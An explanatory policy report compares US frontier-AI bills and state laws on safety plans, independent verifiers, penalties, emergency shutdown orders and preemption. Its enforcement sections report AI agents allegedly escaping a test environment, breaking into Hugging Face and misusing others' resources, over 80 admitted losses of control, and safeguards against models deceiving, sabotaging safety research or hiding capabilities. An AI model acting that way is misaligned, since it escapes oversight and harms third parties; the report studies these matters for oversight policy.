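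These changes make the duty realistic but slow to take effect. If the president signed the bill on 1 February 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 31 July 2027. If the Under Secretary then took six months to license the first IVO, very large developers would have until the end of January 2029 to hire one. The first report might not arrive until July 2029, almost two and a half years after Congress had hurried to pass the bill. Companies would have to hire a compliance auditor sooner, by 1 February 2028, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing that audit.

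Probably fewer than ten companies would count as very large, so a handful of IVOs could cover them. Finding independent IVOs may be harder than finding enough of them, because most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or been paid by them. The Under Secretary could license only applicants that had demonstrated their independence from the AI industry. A strict reading of this rule could exclude most of the qualified people, while a loose one would weaken it.

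Licensing would counter the race to the bottom that Bullock describes. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if a model the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. This would give IVOs a reason to report problems their clients would rather not hear about.

The bill also removes another source of pressure by giving IVOs immunity. A licensed IVO could not be sued in federal or state court over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by willful misconduct. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed its obligations and the department's guidance would not have committed willful misconduct as a matter of law. The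 definition of willful misconduct comes from the federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

There is a reasonable case for some protection, because a testing firm with $20 million in yearly revenue could not insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, and few firms might apply without a shield. But the bill would remove the lawsuits that Bullock regards as the last restraint on lenient auditors, and it would not replace them with fines, since its civil penalties for the assessment system apply only to developers. An IVO that knowingly misled the department would risk its license, and lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but a merely careless IVO would face few penalties. A cap on damages would probably still attract applicants, while giving them more reason to be careful than the bill's shield would.

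### Penalties and who can sue

California's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The FRONTIER Act also sets a maximum of $1 million, but each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation.

The daily rule makes the largest difference when a company fails to act. A developer that left its safety plan unpublished for 100 days could owe up to $100 million under the federal bill. In California it might owe $1 million if a court treated the delay as a single violation. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue and $100 million is almost two days.

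The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft of the federal text, which had the same daily rule, might be less strict than state law in some cases. The state statutes do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day, so a state could try to charge several violations on one day. Whether it succeeded would depend on how courts count violations, and the difference would matter mostly for a company that broke several promises at once.

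The US attorney general, or any state attorney general who had signed up to receive reports under the bill, could sue for penalties and ask a court to order compliance. If the Under Secretary never wrote the rules for signing up, the states could not read the reports or sue.

A federal case would also pause state suits already under way until it ended, as well as bar new ones. A state could resume its suit only if a court dismissed the federal case without deciding the merits. This would spare companies from defending the same claim in many courts. It would also let an administration friendly to the companies file its own suit, settle it cheaply and, depending on the form of the settlement, block the states permanently.

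Trahan's November revision would add civil penalties for near misses, according to the Bureau of AI. If companies were fined for the near miss itself, they would have a reason to hide it, whereas a fine for failing to report one would encourage disclosure.

### Employees as a check

Outside auditors see mostly what the company shows them, so they depend on employees to tell them where to look. California's law protects employees who report dangers, but New York's final act and the July text of the FRONTIER Act have no whistleblower section.

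Bullock points out that state laws, including California's, already protect people who report violations of federal law, so restoring the June draft's clause on those reports would add little. His preferred model is a separate Senate bill from Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, which would protect anyone at an AI company who tells a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security.

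Whistleblower protection would be the easiest gap to close in a fast bill. Legislative text exists at both the state and federal levels, a Republican wrote the federal version, and the protection needs no new agency or testing method. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks there may be supermajorities in Congress for such protection, though he calls the evidence less clear than for export controls.

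### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would replace improvised measures, like the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, with a set procedure.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement. The order could be narrow. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the Secretary could have barred OpenAI from running hacking tests on the model until the company had sealed the test environment, while allowing its other work to continue.

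The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgment. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip that step if the danger were too imminent to wait.

1. The order would take effect at once, and the company would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing.
2. The Secretary, or an officer whom the Secretary chose, would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest.
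3. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April, 45 days after it began, unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final order. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons.
4. A final order issued on 15 April would last 90 days, until 14 July. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

No court could review the provisional order before the final one, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A company might therefore lose its main product for about six weeks because of one official's decision. It could then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully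 could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill defines the trigger loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk of the listed disasters. Read literally, a risk is "present" as soon as it exists, even if the disaster is unlikely for years, so most leading models might qualify. A court would probably read "imminent" more narrowly, but the company could not seek a ruling until the final order.

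The Secretary would also have to prepare a technical assessment only if the department had published methods for doing so. A Secretary who never published any could therefore act on less evidence. The rule should instead encourage the Secretary to publish the methods, and set a deadline for doing so.

A Secretary who is reluctant to act is as much of a problem as one who is too eager. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would not have to act. State attorneys general would have no part in enforcing emergency orders. The bill would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from a repeat of June, though a president could still claim another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign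 rivals.

An order would also be of limited use against a model whose weights the developer had already released. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, but not a stranger who had downloaded a copy and was running it alone.

### Other versions of the emergency power

Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill with a stricter procedure, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this, since it was the target in June. Still, its proposal would have a judge review the case before the company lost its product, and judges do issue urgent orders within hours when they have to.

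California may move in the other direction. A state report of 16 November recommended letting state officials halt a model immediately, with court review afterwards, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Anadolu news agency. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and the state's emergency-services office would investigate after every order. The recommendations are not binding. The governor-elect plans to work on them with the legislature from January, according to the Bureau of AI.

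The third federal proposal is the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" along with due process.

| Proposal | Who could halt a model | Required danger | When a court is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | Present or impending catastrophic risk | After the final order, up to 45 days later |
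| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape | Before the model stops |
| SAFE AI Act announcement | No official named | "Serious and immediate danger" | No detail beyond "due process" |
| California recommendation | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control | After the order, with a temporary injunction possible |

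California's reference to losing control matters for events like the Hugging Face break-in. Baker Botts notes that no recent incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Under the Anthropic draft, an official would have to show that the next escape could plausibly cause harm on that scale, while California's wording would require only evidence that the developer might lose control.

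All four proposals leave a gap between nonbinding advice and emergency powers. Under the July text, if an IVO found that a company's precautions were poor but no disaster was near, the Secretary could not use the emergency power and the company could ignore the advice. A corrective order requiring the developer to fix a named weakness by a set date would cover this case and let officials act earlier and less drastically. Trahan has not released the full text of her revision, so it is too early to tell how far it would go. The Bureau of AI reports that the revision would guarantee IVOs embedded access to developers, which would help them find such weaknesses but would not by itself make a company fix them.

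An order also works only if the company can carry it out. The Bureau of AI recommends that companies rehearse a shutdown and record how long it takes and what else stops working. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but the FRONTIER Act's list of topics for safety plans does not include shutdown capability. If hospitals or power companies relied on a suspended model, suddenly halting it could also cause harm.

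### Which of these powers belong in a fast bill

Advocacy groups and at least one lawmaker were already seeking stronger powers before any catastrophe. In September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding standards. It asked for mandatory independent audits and for standards set by the government rather than the companies. A month after OpenAI's disclosure, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act. After a disaster many more members would seek similar additions, probably with less time to consider the wording.

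The emergency power needs no regulations, so it would be available on the day the president signed the bill. It may also have the votes to pass. Crowell & Moring report bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches, though "kill switch" can mean either a legal power to halt a model or a technical means of doing so.

The main argument against including emergency powers is that they are easy to abuse and hard to take back. An administration could use them against a company that had annoyed it, and the six weeks without court review would be long enough to do serious damage. A fast bill could keep most of the July procedure with two short amendments. The definition of "imminent" should require that the disaster could happen within a stated number of weeks, and a judge should be able to review a provisional order within days.

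Audits are less suited to a bill passed quickly. Congress could copy the compliance audit in a page or two, and it would be useful even if the first reports were uneven. But Congress cannot create testing methods by statute, so the IVO system would have to begin as an instruction to write rules. The immunity clause could wait until the Government Accountability Office reports on the IVO market, including what keeps firms out of it, within a year of enactment. Congress could then decide whether fear of lawsuits is the obstacle.

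## What carrying out the state laws has shown so far

California's disclosure and reporting rules have applied since 1 January 2026, so federal drafters can study eleven months of practice as well as the text. In that time, a watchdog group has accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety plan, and the state attorney general has sued the company under older laws over the Hugging Face break-in. New York spent the year building the office that will administer the RAISE Act from January 2027.

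### Published safety plans

SB 53 turned the developers' voluntary safety plans into legal commitments without making them uniform. Committee staff at the California Assembly wrote that the bill did not prescribe particular standards for the disclosures. Plans can therefore comply whether they are detailed or as thin as Bullock found xAI's to be.

Outsiders have trouble listing all the frameworks because California does not make developers register, and each company publishes its framework on its own website. Anyone who wants to compare them must first work out which companies had more than $500 million in revenue, a figure that private companies need not disclose. New York's registration requirement will give its officials a list of the companies covered there.

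*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an academic comparison, was published in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline for what companies wrote when publication was voluntary. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison on the 2026 frameworks to find out whether the law improved them. The paper makes a sensible case for assessing frameworks criterion by criterion, because generic guidance often leaves developers unsure what to fix. Detailed results can show each developer which items it failed and help regulators decide whether they need further rules.

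Such a score would not show whether a company had complied with SB 53, because a vague plan can satisfy the statute while failing most criteria that a risk specialist would apply. A poor score would have legal consequences only if Congress put the criteria into law or had an agency do so.

The same paper explains that companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must already give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria, so a federal minimum standard might require little new work from them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that California and New York require as identical, so from January one set of documents should serve both states.

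### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report published with it, this was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, then claimed that the release had breached the framework, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune).

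OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before it released the model.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company had explained this in the system card. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, based on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

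The critics disputed both steps. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the framework looked ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release.

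Under the Midas Project's reading, the High rating alone made the extra safeguards mandatory, while under OpenAI's, the requirement depends on the model's autonomy, which the company admits it has no definitive way to measure. OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties differently. It applied the safeguards for the High level in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but it concluded that the extra safeguards were unnecessary even though it lacked a definitive test of autonomy. That choice may have been reasonable, since the proxy tests supported it, but the law gave nobody outside the company a say in it before the release.

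SB 53 does not settle who interprets an unclear plan. The attorney general would have to sue and persuade a court that the company had broken a commitment, while the company, which wrote the commitment, could explain what it had meant. Developers must publish material changes within 30 days, but this helps only if a clarification counts as a change. If it does not, a developer could narrow a commitment by clarifying it as soon as it became inconvenient.

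Whether OpenAI broke the law therefore remains open. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office does not appear to have taken public action under SB 53 over this model. It may have found no violation, may have judged the case too weak to bring, or may still be investigating.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. The dispute is still modest evidence in the law's favor, because before 2026 a company that departed from its voluntary plan risked bad publicity, while OpenAI had to defend its conduct as lawful and faced possible penalties in the millions of dollars.

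Federal drafters could learn more from this dispute than from the statute alone. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could set minimum requirements that make companies state, for every threshold, which safeguards apply, what evidence triggers them and what the company will do if its tests are inconclusive. Congress could also bar developers from relying on a new interpretation for models they have already released. A compliance auditor would not have solved the problem, because the auditor would have faced the same ambiguous clause.

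### What California's emergency office collects

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs the reporting system through its cybersecurity center. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers and members of the public use the same secure portal. The portal accepts reports of critical safety incidents and large developers' regular summaries assessing catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Submissions are confidential.

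As of August 2026, the office's page gave no count of the reports received. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any developer has filed one, or whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in as a precaution even though the law probably did not require it to. They also cannot tell whether the summaries arrive on time. The portal shows that a state can open a channel soon after enactment and take both kinds of filing in one place, but not that the filings are good.

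The first public evidence should come in 2027, when Cal OES must begin publishing information about safety incidents once a year. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes this information as anonymized and aggregated. It will probably not include the summaries of internal risk, because the duty to publish covers incidents.

That first summary may be nearly empty even though 2026 was not a quiet year. In November, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* disclosed that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. If none of these did, Cal OES could correctly report no such incidents for the year, although OpenAI had told another state office about dozens. Legislators who saw only the Cal OES figure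 could wrongly conclude that no company had lost control of its agents.

A better summary would give both the number of reports received and the number that met the definition, and list voluntary reports separately. Congress could require this in one sentence of the law. These figures would reveal no trade secrets, and they would let readers tell whether no incidents occurred or the definition excluded those that did.

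### New York's office

New York has had more to build because its law creates a regulator rather than adding a task to an existing one. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) sits within the Department of Financial Services (DFS). On 21 September 2026, almost six months after signing the final act, Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

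The slow start was less serious than it looks. DFS staff with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were working on the law before Gilman arrived, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state's technology and emergency services departments helped, and the governor promised more full-time staff within weeks or months. But when New York begins enforcing its law, the office will have had its first permanent employee for only about three months.

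DFS opened the registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. Companies that do not register face penalties. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against them, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The state's guidance has settled some practical questions that the federal text leaves open. The New York entries in the following table come from Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide.

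| Question | New York | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| When can developers start filing? | Portal opened 52 days before the duties begin | Channel due within 180 days after the president signs |
| Does a 24-hour warning to the police replace the ordinary report? | No, the 72-hour report is still due | Unclear |
| When are summaries of internal risk due? | Within 30 days after each quarter ends, unless the office agrees to another schedule | Normally every three months |
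| How often must a company renew its registration? | Every two years, or sooner if its details change or a model changes owner | Yearly, or sooner after such a change |
| What is the daily penalty for failing to file the ownership statement? | $1,000, after notice and a hearing | $10,000 |

The rule on the 24-hour warning is worth copying because a company dealing with a deadly emergency should not have to ask its lawyers whether calling the police satisfies the other duty. Congress could put the answer in the statute so that a new federal agency would not have to spend time working it out. New York's rules already match the FRONTIER Act's on amended reports and on when the 72-hour clock starts.

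New York's schedule also suggests that the 180 days in the FRONTIER Act may be too short. The state took about seven and a half months after the final act was signed to open its portal, even with an established regulator in charge. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary six months to open a reporting channel and write regulations on safety plans, possibly while still hiring. CAISI would be a sensible temporary recipient for the reports because it already has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, according to CSIS.

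New York's office can write binding rules, but so far developers are working largely from DFS guidance, including on the quarterly filing dates. Guidance is quick to write and revise, which suits a new office, but it generally binds companies less firmly than a regulation. There is little experience yet to show how far DIGIT can go in demanding better safety plans.

In November Hochul also opened the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. Infobae reports that the center will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks. California has no comparable arrangement under SB 53. New York may be the first state where someone other than the developer routinely reviews the quality of these frameworks, though a critical review would not by itself force a company to rewrite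 one. Federal drafters who worry about the shortage of qualified auditors could learn from how the center recruits its staff and who pays for its work.

New York's penalties have a weakness that a federal law modeled on them could repeat. National Law Review describes the $1 million and $3 million penalties as applying to specified failures by large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish transparency reports, but these fines would not apply to them. A young laboratory with investors' money and little revenue could therefore ignore the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents without risking such a fine. The state attorney general created an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, and its lawyers could perhaps use other statutes against such a company.

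### The lawsuit against OpenAI

In February, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters that his office would build expertise through an AI oversight program, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. After the Hugging Face break-in he opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents. He said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) that developers have a legal duty to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing.

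CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported OpenAI's response that it looked forward to providing information. Bonta sued about seven weeks later, on 16 November, alleging that the company had answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and had refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

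Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, after assuring the public that it used secure test environments and constant monitoring. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. If he can prove that, it will matter for the federal debate over incidents that a developer should have known about, because OpenAI's reporting period might have started before the attack began.

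OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to stronger safeguards since July. The figure of 80 came from OpenAI itself, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

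The suit makes two claims. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, meaning harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Neither seeks penalties under SB 53, but the first could draw on it indirectly, because a business practice that violates another statute can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

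The choice of laws is surprising because the allegations resemble what SB 53 prohibits. Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and of making misleading statements about safeguards. But SB 53 makes only the published framework enforceable, and its ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and compliance with that framework. A company could break an internal rule on test environments without violating either provision. The state would also have to connect a break-in that hurt nobody to catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of mass casualties and billion-dollar damage.

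The remedies probably influenced the decision too. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation. Under the older laws, the state is asking for court orders changing how OpenAI operates, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count far more violations, for instance by counting each misleading statement separately, but the power to order changes in the company's testing would still matter much more than the fines.

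This is evidence against the idea that enacting SB 53 federally would give the government the tool it needs after an incident like the one in July. It does not prove that the law failed, since prosecutors often prefer older statutes whose meaning the courts have settled because an untested law carries more risk of losing. TheWrap's *Rob Bonta* reported that Bonta also told a conference that state enforcement could work hand in hand with legislation by Congress. But to cover such cases, a federal version would have to add at least the power to ask a court for changes in a company's conduct, as the FRONTIER Act does.

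Congress could also require developers to preserve logs and internal reports of any loss of control and to give them to the federal agency on request. Investigators learned about the 80 cases by asking OpenAI after a public scandal, and are still arguing about the details in the subpoena dispute. New York will require companies to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but a safety plan does not record what went wrong in a particular test. Without a federal duty to preserve and hand over these records, officials would depend on the short incident report and whatever they could get by subpoena.

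### What compliance costs

Neither California nor New York appears to have published a figure for what compliance costs, so claims about the burden on companies go beyond the evidence. For compliance, National Law Review's guide recommends that a company prepare a memorandum on whether the law covers it, an inventory of publications, a plan for reporting incidents, a calendar of filings and a file of evidence to support its public statements. It also suggests rehearsing an incident. Large developers in New York will also pay assessments to the state, but the guide doesn't include the amount.

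These tasks need only a few lawyers, engineers and security staff. If a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold employed ten people on compliance at $300,000 each, it would spend $3 million a year, or 0.6% of revenue. The true figure could be several times higher and still be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The additional cost is lower for companies that already had a safety plan, as California's legislators believed the major developers did.

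Keeping the promises in a safety plan would cost a company more than filing the paperwork. Had OpenAI accepted the Midas Project's reading, it might have had to delay GPT-5.3-Codex until the additional safeguards were ready, and delaying a major product by a few weeks can cost more than a year of paperwork. A company can reduce that cost by promising less. Cost estimates based only on filings would therefore miss the main burden on a careful company and the main reason for a less careful one to write a weak plan.

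### What Congress would know in 2027

CSIS describes the states as test beds for federal policy, and that description already fits the laws' paperwork requirements. A federal agency could adopt New York's filing rules and a portal like California's with few changes, and the Codex dispute shows where a framework needs more exact wording. Congress would have much less evidence about whether the laws reduce danger. It could not read the incident reports, and it has no group of developers outside the laws for comparison, because the same few companies fall under every law.

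More evidence will arrive over the next thirteen months, in pieces.

| Date | Event | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York's law and most of the Illinois law take effect, and large developers must have registered in New York | Which companies accept that New York's law covers them |
| From 2027 | California's first yearly summary of incidents | Whether the state definition captures any real events |
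| 30 April 2027 | Summaries for the first quarter fall due in New York, under current guidance | Whether companies file on time |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's framework and audit duties begin, a year after the rest of its law | Whether developers can find independent auditors |

Only some of this will be public. New York's office must also publish a yearly report that summarizes the incident reports, gives its observations on the safety of frontier models and recommends any changes to the act. Those recommendations could be valuable to Congress because they would come from officials who had used the law and read the confidential filings. Congress could get the same advice sooner by asking DIGIT and Cal OES to brief its committees in private.

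New York's law would also let the state and federal governments share the work. Its office can designate a federal reporting standard that a developer may follow instead of the state's. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that a developer that does so would send its federal incident reports to New York at the same time, and that failing to meet the federal standard would violate the state act. If Congress acted early in 2027, before the federal agency had staff to spare, New York's officials could read the same reports from the first day, provided the federal law left the state act in force.

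## Preemption: what federal law would do to the state laws

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 entirely, in part or not at all. The extent depends on the federal law's preemption clause. New York's office, for example, could keep reading incident reports only if the federal law left the RAISE Act in force.

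### Ceiling, floor and equivalence

A federal ceiling bars states from requiring more than the national rule does. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is the main current example. If it became law, New York could not later require companies to report every incident within 24 hours instead of 72.

A federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, as the federal minimum wage does. Under Trahan's November revision of the same bill, New York could adopt the 24-hour deadline because it is stricter than the federal deadline of 72 hours. The federal deadline would override a state's 15-day deadline.

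Equivalence leaves both laws in force, but the state accepts compliance with the federal rule as compliance with its own. SB 53 has such a clause for incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer that wants to comply through the designated federal rule declares this to the office, and a violation of the federal rule then also violates the state law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal requirements are no longer substantially equivalent or stricter.

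New York's similar clause entitles the state to copies of the federal reports, while California will accept a federal rule that doesn't entitle it to copies. If California designated the FRONTIER Act's rule, its emergency office might stop hearing about incidents unless the state attorney general had signed up for the federal reports.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule would probably qualify in both states, because it is at least as strict as theirs in most respects. The clauses cover only incident reporting, so a developer would still have to meet each state's safety plan requirement. Each state can also choose whether to use the clauses. Congress therefore cannot rely on them to produce a single national rule, but they let states remove some duplication without giving up their laws.

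### From the moratorium to the June draft

In 2025 Congress considered barring state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. That summer's budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to develop or use. Supporters cut the term to five years to seek a compromise, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

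The vote is good evidence that senators disliked a broad ban with nothing in return, but weaker evidence of how they would treat a preemption clause attached to real federal duties, which the Senate has never voted on. If the moratorium had passed, Congress might have no working state model to copy. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act less than three weeks before the vote, and Wiener had not yet added safety plans to SB 53.

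The June 2026 draft was narrower. It would have barred states for three years from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It exempted generally applicable laws and laws about what happens after deployment, such as how companies offer a product to the public. The draft's definition of development, which Bullock quotes, covers what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it meets the safety thresholds for release.

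It was unclear which state laws the bill would displace. According to a document from Trahan's office, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, they would include California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarking AI content. The document called the three frontier laws "federalized", but Roll Call notes that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

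Some commentators thought the draft would preempt only the frontier laws. Bullock considered trading the states' audit, transparency and reporting rules for strong federal ones "a very reasonable compromise", but he doubted that a court would read the text so narrowly. The phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption statute, so judges would have no firm precedent to follow.

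The Future of Privacy Forum illustrates the difficulty with a law on how companies present chatbots to the public. The law would probably survive as a rule about deployment, but if it required companies to train or test the chatbot differently before release, a developer could argue that it regulated development. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that the technology industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reported.

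### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

The sponsors rewrote the clause in July. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives text lists three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. No state or local government could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. Four kinds of state law would survive:

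- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
- rules on how businesses and individuals use AI, as long as they put no duties on developers concerning training, evaluation or release;
- laws that protect minors from harm by AI systems;
- rules on the AI systems that state governments buy or use.

Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, praised the "narrower preemption" in a statement archived by Capitol Releases. AB 2013, for example, would probably survive it, because a summary of training data need not concern catastrophic risk.

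The table shows how each clause would affect several kinds of state law. The last column relies on Trahan's summary of her revision because she has not published the bill text.

| State rule | Ten-year moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July text | Trahan's floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports in the three frontier laws | Barred | Barred for three years | Barred with no end date, on the sponsors' reading | Kept where more protective |
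| California's summaries of training data | Barred | Barred for three years | Probably kept | Probably kept |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, as in New York's 2025 bill | Barred | Barred for three years | Probably kept | Kept |
| Chatbot rules that protect children | Barred | Mostly kept | Kept | Probably kept |
| General fraud and consumer-protection law | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

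The third row is surprising because the July clause, read literally, would stop New York from requiring a safety plan but let it ban the release of a dangerous model. The clause covers only disclosing, auditing and reporting. California's proposed power to halt a model in an emergency would probably survive too, because the section that makes the Commerce Department's procedure exclusive binds only federal officials.

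A company could argue against this reading that Congress wanted states out of the field altogether, because the exception for rules on users applies only if a state imposes no duties on developers concerning training or release. It could also argue that a state ban frustrates the purpose of the federal law, which courts treat as a separate ground for preemption. A state could reasonably answer both arguments by noting that the bill contains no general standard for release and that the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as matched to "the governance functions the Act occupies".

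A more basic problem is that the bill does not define "new". The same summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause is aimed at, so the sponsors plainly meant to displace them, but the word can be read in at least two other ways.

It could mean new in time, in which case duties already in force when the president signed the bill would continue, but states could not add to them. SB 53 would survive, but Illinois's audit duty might not, because it does not begin until 2028, even though the governor signed it in 2026.

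The word could also mean new in content, so that a state could not go beyond the federal duties but could enforce matching ones of its own. Under that reading, California could keep its requirement to publish a plan but lose the plan topics that the federal list leaves out. A court might consult the sponsors' summary, but the text of the law would count for more. Deleting the word would settle the question in the sponsors' favor, and naming the three state laws would do so more clearly.

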